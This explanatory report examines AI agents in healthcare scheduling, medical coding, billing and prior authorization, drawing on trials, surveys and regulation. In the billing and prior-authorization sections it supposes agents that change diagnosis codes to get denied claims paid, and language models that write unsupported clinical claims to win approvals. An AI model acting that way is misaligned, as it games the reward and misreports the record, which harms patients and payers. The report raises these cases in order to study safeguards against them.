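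*Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) describes a scheduling agent called CareConnect that must detect emergencies. The paper compares the agent with a human receptionist success rate of 85 percent, which is estimated from industry data. A clinic can't use that estimate to tell whether the agent would miss more emergencies than its own receptionists do.

In a better test, simulated patients would call about something routine and mention a worrying symptom only in passing, or only when asked. Researchers could give the same calls to agents and experienced receptionists, and count how many patients each group passed to a clinician.

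### Online triage in general practice

British general practices already have years of experience with software that comes between patients and receptionists. In many, patients describe their problem on an online form, and staff or software decide how soon someone should see them. *Challenges to quality in contemporary, hybrid general practice* (Payne, Dakin and colleagues, 2024) followed 12 practices, eight of them in England, from 2021 to 2023. Some staff said triage let them offer same-day appointments to patients who needed them, and some clinicians had more time for complicated cases.

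Payne and colleagues also found that reports of warning signs such as acute chest pain occasionally ended up in a queue for the next working day because patients had not realized how serious their symptoms were. The software told other patients to call an ambulance when they knew they didn't need one. The study was almost entirely qualitative, so it doesn't show how often either happened.

Patients who were older or sicker, or had more complex needs, sometimes found the forms impossible to complete, although some patients with hearing impairments preferred writing. Patients who understood the system learned which answers would get them an appointment with a doctor, which left fewer appointments for everyone else.

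The forms did not necessarily save staff time. In practices that used them for everyone, staff had to type in the requests of patients who phoned or walked in. The forms produced more information than staff could read, and a patient with three problems often had to submit three requests. The pace and risk of triage added to stress, sick leave and turnover. Some practices had begun to limit their use of the systems or drop them.

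Gage, Herron and colleagues (2026), in *English general practice in a period of change*, found similar strain at 22 practices in 2022. Staff felt overwhelmed by an "explosion" of electronic messages. Receptionists felt unqualified to triage, and patients disliked having them do it. At the average practice, about three-quarters of patients' comments on contact and access were negative. The researchers sent their survey by text message and typically got answers from about 11 percent of patients, so they probably heard least from people excluded by online systems.

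A voice agent could avoid some of these problems. The patient doesn't need to type or have an internet connection, and the agent can take several requests in one call and ask follow-up questions that aren't on a fixed form. But it still depends on what the patient thinks is worth mentioning. If she describes chest pain as "a bit of indigestion", the agent will need to ask the right question, as a receptionist would.

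### When the patient sends her own agent

Patients have also begun to use their own agents. In October 2026, Zocdoc, an online booking company, opened its platform to agents that search for doctors and book on patients' behalf. Agents have to register with Zocdoc and get the patient's consent before they book or cancel, according to *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026). Zocdoc says its agent traffic has grown nearly 30-fold since July, but the total could still be small if it started from a low number. Its chief executive called the decision a "contrarian move", because much of the industry remains wary.

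Bruce (2026) reports in *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, thinks health systems must either block patients' agents or build their own. Blocking patients' agents would keep a person or the hospital's own software in contact with the patient, but it would also take a useful tool from patients who can't spend a morning on hold.

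In the knee case, the patient might tell her agent about the stairs and ask it to find an MRI appointment. A good agent would always mention the stairs to the hospital, which a shy or hurried patient might not do. A poor one would send only the order and her free dates, leaving staff no tone of voice or passing remark to notice. An agent could also learn to exaggerate, as some patients already do on online forms. If agents can check for cancelled slots every minute, patients with agents will tend to get those slots before patients who phone.

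Zocdoc's consent rule protects a patient from a booking she didn't want, but it doesn't ensure that the clinic knows what she told her agent. When a request is unclear, the clinic's staff need a way to reach the patient herself.

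## Suggested codes and deference in coding and billing

A medical coder assigns codes based on what clinicians wrote in the chart, and software now often processes the chart before she reads it. She defers to the software when she accepts a code because the software suggested it, without checking that the chart supports it.

### From a chart to a list of codes

The knee MRI needs only a few codes, but a hospital stay can need many more. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a disguised example from Taiwan. A woman fell and broke her right wrist, and surgeons fixed the bone with metal hardware. Her discharge summary also lists high blood pressure, a swollen left kidney and cancer that had spread to a muscle.

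The coder first picks the primary diagnosis, normally the main reason for the stay, which here is the broken wrist. She adds a code for the operation and then decides which of the other conditions belong on the claim. Taiwan uses about 71,900 diagnosis codes and 78,500 procedure codes, so she has to get details such as the side and the exact bone right. Coders there told the researchers that they work mainly from the discharge diagnosis but also consult the operation note and other sections.

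The rules leave coders some discretion. In Taiwan, if a hospital treated several diseases during one stay, the coder may choose any of them as the primary diagnosis, according to *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* (Lu, Liou and colleagues, 2025). Under the US guidelines, as described in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a condition counts as a secondary diagnosis if it required clinical evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay or extra nursing care. High blood pressure would count if nurses gave the patient tablets for it every day. The cancer is harder to judge, because the surgical team may have changed her care in response to it or only noted it.

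These choices affect what the hospital earns. Insurers mostly pay US hospitals a set amount for each stay based on its diagnosis-related group, and secondary diagnoses can move a stay into a higher-paying group, as *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* explains. The paper comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose member companies are health insurers.

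### When to query the clinician

A coder may not make a diagnosis. Suppose a patient's hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, drops after surgery, and the doctor orders daily blood tests but never writes "anemia". The coder can't add anemia from the lab results, but she can send the doctor a written question, called a query. She should also query when two notes contradict each other, a detail she needs is missing, or the chart doesn't seem to support a diagnosis the doctor wrote. In the wrist case, she might ask whether cancer had weakened the bone, because a fracture caused by disease has a different code.

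A coder who asks a doctor "Does she have acute blood loss anemia?" encourages the doctor to say yes, especially if the message mentions a higher payment. Asking "What diagnosis, if any, explains the drop in hemoglobin?" leaves the answer to the doctor. Under US professional standards, a coder should not lead the doctor or mention payment. But every query delays the bill, and a coder with a daily quota has a reason to skip it.

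Some programs now send such prompts automatically, while the doctor is still writing the note. If a doctor clicks "agree" on a mistaken diagnosis without thinking, the coder later sees a signed diagnosis and has little reason to doubt it, so her review will probably not catch the mistake.

### Automation bias, anchoring and justified reliance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. A coder shows this bias if she accepts "left wrist" from the software although the operation note in front of her records the right wrist.

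Anchoring is a person's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, whatever its source. The same coder might also have accepted "left wrist" from a colleague's draft.

Reliance is justified when the software is right so often that checking is not worth the effort. If q is the chance that a suggestion is right, L is the cost of a wrong code and C is the cost of checking, and if a check always finds the error, the coder can reasonably skip it when

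**(1 − q)·L < C**

Suppose checking a suggested code takes 3 minutes and fixing a wrong one takes an hour. If the software is right 98 percent of the time, skipping the check adds an average of 1.2 minutes of rework, so the coder should skip it. If the software is right 90 percent of the time, skipping the check adds an average of 6 minutes, so the coder should check. But the hospital may underestimate the damage from a wrong code if it counts its own rework and ignores the harm of a wrong diagnosis in the patient's record.

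A coder also needs a separate q for each kind of code, since the software may be reliable on pneumonia but poor on rare diseases. She can rarely know these figures unless someone audits the software and shows her the results.

The clearest measurement of deference comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 20 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

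The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it can't separate automation bias from anchoring, because no group saw the same suggestions under a colleague's name. The product's run of 10 correct answers also gave the radiologists some reason to trust it.

### The Scandinavian trial

Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, tested the Easy-ICD tool on discharge summaries from a Swedish gastrointestinal department. The tool suggested five to seven codes for each note. Fifteen participants from Norway and Sweden, most with more than five years of coding experience, each coded ten long notes online and then ten short ones. Six had the tool only for the long notes, and the other nine only for the short ones.

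| Notes | Median time without tool | Median time with tool | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 270 seconds | 121.5 seconds | 62% | 67% |
| Short | 101.5 seconds | 119 seconds | 60% | 70% |

The researchers report that the tool cut the median time on long notes by 46 percent. They calculated this from an estimated difference of 123 seconds, which is smaller than the gap between the two medians in the table. The tool did not significantly change the time on short notes. Neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant, and on long notes the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of nearly 20.

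The trial compared different people on the same notes, which were in Swedish. Six of the nine people who coded the long notes without the tool were Norwegian, while five of the six who had the tool were Swedish. Some of the time saved may therefore reflect people reading their own language. This could also help explain why the tool saved no time on short notes, when the mostly Norwegian group had it.

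The statistical tests also treated the 300 coded notes as independent, although they came from only 15 people. The tool covered only digestive diseases. One senior coder set the correct answers and could discuss difficult cases with a second coder.

### The Taiwanese trial

In *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) studied coders during their ordinary work at a hospital in Kaohsiung. Ten certified coding specialists took part for 13 weeks in late 2024, and the analysis covers 10,688 discharge summaries. On a weekly rotation, each specialist coded by hand or with one of three AI models, without knowing which model. An eleventh specialist, who was close to retirement, did not want to use the AI interface and withdrew.

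The coders worked significantly faster with every model than by hand. They saved the most time with PubMedGPT-2, followed by BioMistral and then HAN, but BioMistral was the most accurate. On the trial's records, it had an F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) of at least 0.75, compared with 0.53 for PubMedGPT-2 and 0.22 for HAN. About two-thirds of the codes HAN predicted were wrong, yet coders still finished sooner with it than by hand. They may have rejected its bad suggestions quickly, or accepted some without checking. Differences between weeks may also have contributed, since the analysis did not adjust for them.

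The researchers conclude that the coders remained accurate, but the paper's main text doesn't compare their accuracy with and without AI. The researchers also appear to have treated the coders' final codes as correct when scoring the models. If so, a coder who accepted a wrong suggestion would have raised the model's score.

The share of summaries that the coders completed with AI help rose from 37 percent in October to 91 percent in December. This measures how much they used the system, which depended partly on the rotation, and not how many suggestions they accepted. In 1,947 satisfaction ratings, coders with less than ten years of experience were less satisfied than senior ones. The researchers suggest that junior coders may have felt unsure how to check the suggestions, although ten people are too few to settle this.

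Suggested codes can need a lot of checking. In an earlier study at the same hospital, Lu and colleagues compared an AI tool's codes with a professional coder's for 2,632 stays in early 2023. All the codes matched in about 17 percent of stays, and in another 28 percent the tool missed the primary diagnosis. A tool can also perform worse at a different hospital. BioMistral's score fell from 0.75 to 0.62 at a second Taiwanese hospital, where doctors organized their notes differently.

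### How to test acceptance of wrong suggestions

Neither trial reported how often coders accepted a wrong suggestion. The Scandinavian researchers had planned to examine this, according to their protocol, *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding* (Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2024). Their software logged whether participants accepted, modified or ignored each suggestion.

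A trial that measured it could use old charts, so that no real bill depended on the result. Two senior coders would first agree on the correct codes. For each chart, a random draw would then give the participant no suggestion, a correct one or a plausible wrong one, such as the wrong side of the body, an old illness coded as current or a complication that no doctor had documented. The main result would be

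**P(wrong code | wrong suggestion) − P(same wrong code | no suggestion)**

where P is the share of charts on which coders enter that code. Subtracting the second term removes mistakes that coders would have made anyway.

The researchers should keep wrong suggestions fairly rare, perhaps 8 in 100, because people probably watch less closely for errors that seldom occur. They could present some suggestions as a colleague's draft. If coders accepted wrong codes from a colleague as often as from the tool, anchoring would be a likelier explanation than deference to the tool. They could also make the tool more accurate for some kinds of codes than others and tell the coders which. Coders who rely on it sensibly would check more where it is less accurate.

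Suppose coders enter a particular wrong code 5 percent of the time unaided and 35 percent of the time when the tool suggests it. If the tool makes 8 wrong suggestions in 100 charts, it causes 2.4 extra errors. If correct suggestions reduce the error rate on the other 92 charts from 20 percent to 12 percent, they prevent about 7.4 errors. The tool would improve accuracy overall, but a hospital should still check whether the new errors mostly increase the amounts it bills.

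Such a trial would cover only the charts that coders see. A vendor's account in HIT Consultant (2025) describes a system that sends charts straight to billing when the software's confidence in the codes is above a set threshold. The hospital or the vendor has to choose that threshold, and the hospital will need to audit a sample of these charts to learn whether the threshold is too low.

### What suggestion tools look for

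A tool that searches only for missing diagnoses can make coding more accurate and still cause overpayment. Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 claims. Fifty leave out a diagnosis that the chart supports, and fifty include one that it doesn't. If each mistake changes the payment by $5,000, the underpayments and overpayments cancel out. The tool then finds 40 of the missing diagnoses, and the coder correctly adds all of them. The number of mistakes falls from 100 to 60, but payers now overpay by a net $200,000 because nobody looked for the unsupported diagnoses.

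Vendors have a reason to build such tools because hospitals will pay for software that increases revenue. *Policy brief*, an article on AI scribes (software that drafts notes from recordings of visits), describes how marketing has shifted from saving doctors time to raising income. It cites a July 2025 announcement in which the vendor Ambience Healthcare claimed that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". According to Fierce Healthcare's *Ambience launches AI-powered ICD-10 coding assistant for inpatient care*, the company also says its hospital tool helps doctors write more accurate notes. Both claims could be true. A buyer could ask how often the tool recommends removing a code.

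Insurers say these tools have raised *coding intensity*, meaning that hospitals bill for sicker-looking patients without giving correspondingly more care. A March 2026 BCBSA report attributed about a fifth of a 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member to coding intensity. HFMA (2026), an association of healthcare finance managers, reports that the same research put the extra spending at $2.3 billion over three years. Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026) reports that in the top tenth of hospitals, complex cases rose from about 47 percent to almost 60 percent of the admissions that could be coded that way, compared with a rise of about 4 percentage points elsewhere.

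In a second analysis, published in September 2026, BCBSA found that the share of inpatient cases hospitals billed as complex rose from 37 percent at the start of 2023 to 40 percent at the end of 2025, according to Common Dreams' *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices*. BCBSA put the extra cost to its companies at $942 million. Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI* adds that $653 million of this came from about 55,000 additional complex cases, or roughly $11,800 each. At the hospitals where coding intensity grew fastest, more bowel operations counted as complex, but intensive care, transfusions and repeat operations did not increase.

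Hospitals and vendors dispute the interpretation. The American Hospital Association calls the accusations unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) and says hospitals are treating older and sicker patients. Vendors told LaPointe that their tools correct years of incomplete documentation (*Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, 2026).

The insurers' evidence that these codes are rising is stronger than their evidence that AI is the cause. BCBSA infers AI's role from claims patterns, and its members gain if payers reject more of these codes. Its use of transfusions as a test is also questionable. RACmonitor argues that requiring a transfusion before a hospital can report anemia from blood loss conflicts with the coding guidelines, under which evaluation or monitoring can be enough. The most troubling finding is from an audit at the hospital system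 where one anemia diagnosis in maternity patients rose most steeply. Fewer than 20 percent of those cases met the clinical criteria, according to Fortune (2026). But this is one system with an extreme increase, so the figure can't be applied to hospitals in general.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, which does not come from an insurer or vendor, followed 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe. It measured their billing in relative value units, which US payers use to price physicians' work. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit than the others. They also saw more patients, which partly explains why they billed 1.81 more units per week. Payers did not deny their claims more often. The scribes may have captured work that doctors used to leave out, or made ordinary visits look more complicated. An auditor would have to compare the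 notes with what happened in the visits to tell which.

### Liability under the False Claims Act

If Medicare or another federal program pays for the care, an unsupported code can lead to liability under the False Claims Act. The Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the government does not have to prove that anyone intended to commit fraud. An honest mistake does not create liability, and the false information has to matter to payment.

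Liability can far exceed the overpayment. Courts can award three times the government's loss plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim. A hospital that knowingly overbilled Medicare by a total of $500,000 on 100 claims could owe $1.5 million in damages and at least $1.4 million in penalties.

Suppose a tool often suggests malnutrition, and an internal audit finds that 40 percent of the suggestions that coders accepted had no support in the chart. If managers keep using the tool unchanged, the government could argue that they recklessly disregarded the truth, and blaming the software would be a poor defense. They would be in a much better position if they corrected the tool and repaid the money. Medicare rules require repayment anyway once a hospital identifies an overpayment. The vendor could also face a claim if it knowingly caused the false bills.

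A coder who notices the pattern can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15 to 30 percent of any money recovered. The Act also forbids employers from retaliating against her. The Act does not cover the knee patient's claim, because the patient's employer plan is private. Private insurers rely on contracts, audits and other fraud laws.

### What a biller decides about an unpaid balance

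Suppose the knee patient's payer refuses the MRI claim because the approval named a different site. The biller first has to find out who is responsible for the unpaid amount. US payers mark each unpaid amount with a code. "CO", for contractual obligation, generally means that the provider may not charge the patient, so the biller must correct the claim, appeal it or write off the amount. "PR", for patient responsibility, covers amounts such as the deductible and allows the biller to charge the patient, but the payer may have applied the code wrongly.

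A write-off ends the patient's debt if the biller records it as charity care. If she records it as bad debt, the provider no longer expects payment, but a collection agency may still pursue the patient for it. The law also limits what billers can forgive. Routinely waiving Medicare patients' share of the cost can break federal anti-kickback law, although a provider may waive it for a patient in financial need.

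A payment plan also calls for judgment. If the knee patient owes $1,200, she could pay $100 a month for a year or $50 a month for two. But she may have lost wages because of her knee, so the biller should ask about her income before offering either. If she qualifies for free care, she doesn't need a plan. Nonprofit hospitals in the US must have a financial assistance policy and accept applications for at least 240 days after the first bill.

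### When an agent works the balance queue

An AI agent could go through every unpaid balance each night, check the payer's website, file appeals, text patients about payment plans and send old debts to collections. A biller with hundreds of accounts may never get to a $90 denial, so the agent could win appeals that nobody has time to write. It could also check whether each patient qualifies for charity care before sending a bill.

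But the agent would also make collection the default. When a biller is behind, a small debt often goes uncollected. The agent would take the next collection step on schedule unless someone stopped it. Patients who had not been contacted because the staff were busy would hear from the agent, including those whose bills were wrong.

The order of the queue can also work against patients. Suppose two denied claims are worth $1,200 each, and each appeal has a 60 percent chance of success. If the provider doesn't appeal the first claim, it must absorb the loss, so an appeal is worth $720 on average. For the second, the provider can bill the patient instead and collects half the amount, or $600, on average. A successful appeal would bring in only $600 more than that, so appealing is worth $360 on average. An agent that ranks cases by the provider's expected gain will appeal the first claim sooner,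 although the patient has more to lose from the second. The provider could correct this by including the patient's possible bill in the ranking.

The agent also has to recognize when a patient's reply about a bill raises an issue beyond payment. A patient might answer a text about a payment plan with "I'll try, but my husband just lost his job." An agent that looks only for a yes may enroll her, while a biller would have reason to stop and ask whether she now qualifies for charity care. A biller would also have reason to stop if she said she fell at work. In both cases the agent should pause collection, including any scheduled transfer to a collection agency, until a biller has read her message.

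Some claims are denied because the diagnosis code doesn't support the service. A biller normally sends these back to the coder, who checks the chart again. An agent that providers reward for overturning denials could find that replacing the code gets the claim paid, whether or not the patient has the condition the new code describes. The agent should be able to flag the mismatch but not change the code.

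## Prior authorization: meeting criteria and arguing for a patient

A prior-authorization coordinator tries to prevent a payer's refusal before care is given by showing that the patient meets the payer's written criteria. Much of her work is comparing the patient's chart with those criteria, and software can do a lot of that comparison. She needs judgment when the chart doesn't use the payer's words, or when the patient needs the care but doesn't quite meet the criteria.

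### From the order to the appeal

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on simulated healthcare paperwork, divides the provider's side of a prior authorization request into checking coverage, gathering evidence, submitting the request and dealing with the payer's response. The payer may approve the request, refuse it or ask for more information. The patient's doctor can often ask for a peer-to-peer review, a conversation with a clinician who works for the payer. In all, the coordinator and the doctor face about seven decisions.

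| Decision | Matching | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Does this need approval? | Look up the service in the payer's list | Whether to trust a list that may be out of date |
| Which criteria apply? | Find the payer's current policy | Which policy to use if the patient fits two |
| What evidence to attach? | Find the dates and results the policy lists | Which notes best show the patient's need, and what is missing |
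| When to submit? | Check that no field is empty | Whether a stronger request is worth a few days' delay |
| How to answer a query? | Send the document the payer names | What the reviewer actually doubts |
| Should the doctors talk? | Check the deadline for asking | Whether a conversation would add anything to the chart |
| Should the provider appeal? | Find the form and the deadline | How likely an appeal is to succeed, and what happens to the patient without one |

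Even the first step, looking up whether a drug needs approval, can go wrong. Word & Brown's *Doctors Skeptical of Insurers' Pledges to Rein in Prior Authorization* reports that more than a quarter of physicians in the latest American Medical Association (AMA) survey said their software's information on which drugs need approval was rarely or never accurate. If the software wrongly shows that a drug needs no approval, the patient may find out at the pharmacy that it does.

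A literal answer to a payer's query can also fail. If the payer asks for the "most recent clinical note" and the knee patient last saw her doctor about a cough, the literal answer is the note about the cough. A coordinator would send the note about her knee as well.

A peer-to-peer review is most useful when the doctor can explain something the chart doesn't make clear, and it won't help much if the request only lacks a date. The coordinator usually isn't in the conversation, but she can tell the doctor which criterion the payer thinks the patient fails.

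Many refusals are never appealed. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians’ prior auth burden* reports an earlier AMA survey in which 20 percent of physicians said they always appealed. About two-thirds said they didn't appeal when they expected to lose, and more than half said they didn't when they lacked the time or resources. Expecting to lose can be a sensible reason not to appeal, but a lack of time has nothing to do with whether the patient needs the care.

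### When the chart uses different words

Suppose the knee patient's payer approves an MRI after six weeks of physical therapy without improvement, but waives the six weeks if the knee locks. She has had two weeks of therapy. Her doctor wrote that the knee "gets stuck when she bends it" and that she has to work it loose.

A program that searches for the word "locking" will find nothing and treat the request as four weeks short. The coordinator may realize the doctor described locking in everyday words. But she can't write "locking" on the form herself, because pain or swelling can also stop a knee from straightening, and only a clinician can tell the difference. She can ask the doctor what happens when the knee gets stuck, without suggesting the answer that would win approval. If he concludes that it locks, he can add a dated note to the chart, and she can point the payer's reviewer to it.

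Asking him takes time, and so would a refusal. If the payer is likely to approve the scan eventually, she should hold the request when

**h < (p₂ − p₁)·D**

where h is the number of days she would wait for the doctor's note, p₁ and p₂ are the chances of approval without and with it, and D is the number of days a refusal would add. If the note raises the chance from 50 to 90 percent and a refusal adds 15 days, it is worth waiting up to 6 days. If the request already has an 85 percent chance, the note is worth less than a day's wait and she should send the request now. She won't know these chances exactly, but an experienced coordinator may have a fair idea of which payers refuse a request like this one.

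### Complete, persuasive and truthful requests

A request is complete if it has every field and document the payer requires. It is persuasive if a reviewer in a hurry can see why the patient should get the care. It is truthful if it contains only statements the chart supports and omits nothing that would change the payer's decision.

If a coordinator attached all 80 pages of the knee patient's chart, the request would be complete and truthful, but the reviewer might never find the sentence about her knee on page 61. A letter claiming that she had "failed six weeks of physical therapy" would be more persuasive but false. A letter can also mislead when every sentence in it is true, for instance by describing two weeks of severe pain and leaving out a later note that the knee no longer gets stuck.

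A language model is much better than a keyword search at recognizing that "gets stuck" might mean locking. But it may write "the knee locks" as if the doctor had said so. This is more likely if its developer trains or selects it for the number of approvals it wins, since the payer's own wording is most likely to succeed. A coordinator who checks the letter against the payer's list will find that it appears to meet every criterion. To catch the mistake, she has to check the letter against the chart. Linking each statement to the note behind it makes this quicker, but won't reveal a note that the agent left out.

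### What an agent leaves to the coordinator

If an agent assembles the requests, the coordinator can spend more time checking them and working on the ones it couldn't finish. Patients could benefit, because the agent might notice missing therapy dates on the day of the order, when the doctor still remembers the visit.

A coordinator who assembles a prior authorization request herself also reads the chart, and she may notice that the patient's knee is getting worse and that the request should be urgent. She is less likely to notice this if an AI agent shows her only "criteria met: 3 of 4".

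The clinic also has to decide what the agent does when a patient seems to fail a criterion. The agent could send the request anyway, pass it to the coordinator, or return the order to the doctor as "not eligible". Returning the order is the riskiest choice for the patient. The payer hasn't refused anything, so she has no decision to appeal, and the clinic's denial rate may even improve.

In Chen and colleagues' simulator, nobody can edit a request after submitting it. Real payers often accept a corrected request, but the patient still loses days waiting. The coordinator's judgment is therefore most valuable just before submission, but submission is also the step an agent can most easily complete without her.

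### How much work requests take

The AMA's latest survey of 1,000 practicing physicians found that practices complete an average of 40 prior authorization requests per physician per week, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Prior Auth Still Adversely Affecting Physicians Despite Health Insurers’ Pledge*. These take physicians and staff 13 hours, or about 20 minutes per request. Two in five physicians employ staff who work only on prior authorization.

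Nearly a third of the physicians said payers often or always denied their requests, and 95 percent said the process delayed necessary care. About a quarter said it had led to a serious adverse event, such as a hospital stay, permanent impairment or death. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 35 percent thought payers' criteria were rarely or never based on clinical evidence. The AMA campaigns against prior authorization, and these are physicians' own estimates, so the workload figures are more reliable than the claims that it harmed patients.

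About 60 insurers pledged in June 2025 to reduce and simplify their prior authorization requirements. Two insurer associations have since reported an 11 percent drop in prior authorizations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs remain skeptical of insurers' pledge to ease prior auth*. The average in the AMA's physician survey rose slightly, from 39 requests to 40, but the survey took place before the pledge's first major deadline, so both results may be right.

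Much less is known about coordinators themselves, and nobody seems to have watched them at work as closely as researchers have watched British receptionists. *Practice characteristics and prior authorization costs* reports on 13 clerical staff, 17 nurses and 16 clinicians at nine primary care practices in central New York, who logged their prior-authorization work for up to six weeks. Three of the practices estimated that they had recorded only 50 to 70 percent of it. The study measured what the work cost, so it doesn't show how clerical staff decided what to send.

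### Software on the payer's side

Taction Software, a vendor, cites a 2024 survey in which 84 percent of 93 large health insurers used AI for some operational purpose. That could include answering phones, so the figure doesn't show how many insurers use AI to review prior authorization requests. Taction also cites a January 2026 article by Stanford researchers, who found that many insurers lack robust processes for monitoring their AI tools for errors and bias. If so, some insurers may not know how often their tools are wrong.

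The best-known disputes concern Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that cover Medicare patients. According to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, these plans already use AI in prior authorization, and some say it helps with clinical decisions and reduces paperwork. Advocacy groups argue that AI alone has made some of the decisions. In a Kentucky lawsuit, patients allege that the insurer Humana ignored their individual circumstances by rigidly applying a tool called nH Predict.

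Payers have a reasonable case for checking requests in advance. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) criticizes Medicare's new program but acknowledges that doctors who earn a fee for each service have a reason to order more services. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, cites an estimate that 25 percent of US health spending is waste. A refusal can also spare a patient a procedure that would not help her. Software could apply the same criteria to everyone and approve the clear cases within minutes, leaving the payer's clinicians more time for the rest.

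This argument works best when the chart states plainly whether the patient meets each criterion. For the knee patient, the payer's software might repeat the provider's mistake and report that the chart doesn't mention locking.

Little evidence exists on what happens when payers and providers both use AI. In Chen and colleagues' simulation of the whole exchange, the best provider agents failed every case. In real use, if a payer's program looked for particular phrases, providers would have a reason to use programs that supply them. The payer might then demand more proof, and a small practice without such software would have to find that proof by hand. The exchange could also go well if the payer's system sent the provider's system an exact list of the documents it needs, which would remove the guesswork.

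### Federal deadlines and electronic requests

A CMS (2024) rule covers Medicare Advantage plans, the public programs Medicaid and CHIP, and plans on the federal insurance marketplace. Since January 2026, these payers must give a specific reason when they refuse a request. All except the marketplace plans must decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven calendar days. A payer can obtain an extension to 14 days in total for a non-urgent request (Manatt, *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*).

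A specific reason, such as "no record of six weeks of therapy," helps the coordinator because she then knows to look for the therapist's notes or ask about locking. If the reason is only "not medically necessary," she has to guess what to do.

From January 1, 2027, the same payers must also let providers' software check which services need approval, find out what documents to send, submit a request and receive the answer. TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* reports an industry group's survey in which only one in ten payers was completely ready and 17 percent had not started. Providers don't have to connect, and fewer than a tenth had finished connecting.

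The rule doesn't cover drugs, though CMS (2026) has proposed extending most of it to them, largely from October 2027. The rule also doesn't cover employer plans, so the knee patient's payer doesn't have to meet these deadlines.

### The WISeR model in Medicare

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors directly, has rarely required approval in advance. Since January 1, 2026, a pilot called WISeR has extended reviews to more than a dozen additional procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The procedures include steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. Private companies review requests for approval with the help of AI. A provider can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

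CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) says companies should decide within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. A clinician must review a request before the company refuses it on medical grounds, and the refusal letter must explain the decision in detail. The provider can resubmit as often as it likes and ask for a peer-to-peer review with someone with expertise in the patient's condition. A company may also refuse a request over technical errors. The provider can use Medicare's formal appeals process only after it performs the procedure, bills for it and has the claim denied.

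A coordinator therefore has many chances to argue for a patient before the procedure, if she has time. The companies earn a share of the spending they avert. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports a finding by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that this pay depends on requests that did not lead to a paid claim. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and low quality scores reduce its pay. But it can still profit when a busy office gives up, and the AMA's figures on appeals suggest that many offices do.

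The program started badly. According to letters that CMS sent between January and March, 459 requests in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters, and providers in Washington complained of blank or incomplete ones. When a letter doesn't give the reason for a decision, a coordinator can't respond to it. The New Jersey company said it had fixed most causes of its backlog, and the Arizona company said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review.

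Later accounts suggest that the trouble continued after March. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get within about two weeks. The hospitals also reported hiring staff to handle the paperwork, so automation on the payer's side had created more work for coordinators. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous". Neither account shows how many refusals were wrong. It is also unclear how the software reaches its recommendations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records about the program and warns that AI recommendations can sway the clinicians who are supposed to check them.

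WISeR could run until the end of 2031 or stop much sooner. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the program to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The law that currently funds WISeR expires on December 11, 2026, and the program's opponents may try to block it in the next spending bill.

### State laws that reserve denials for people

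By Taction's count, about a dozen states now require a qualified person to make or approve any refusal on medical grounds. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes several of the newest laws, and EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare* gives the sponsors' account of Colorado's law.

| State | In force | What a refusal requires |
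|---|---|---|
| Washington | June 11, 2026 | A licensed physician or health professional decides, and considers the provider's recommendation and the patient's own circumstances |
| Iowa | July 1, 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer decides, though AI may do the first review |
| Georgia | January 1, 2027 | A person reviews the case with a clinical peer, whose judgment AI may not overrule |
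| Utah | January 1, 2027 | The reviewer uses independent medical judgment and doesn't rely solely on a recommendation |
| Colorado | Signed in 2026 | A qualified person decides from the patient's own history, not only from group data |

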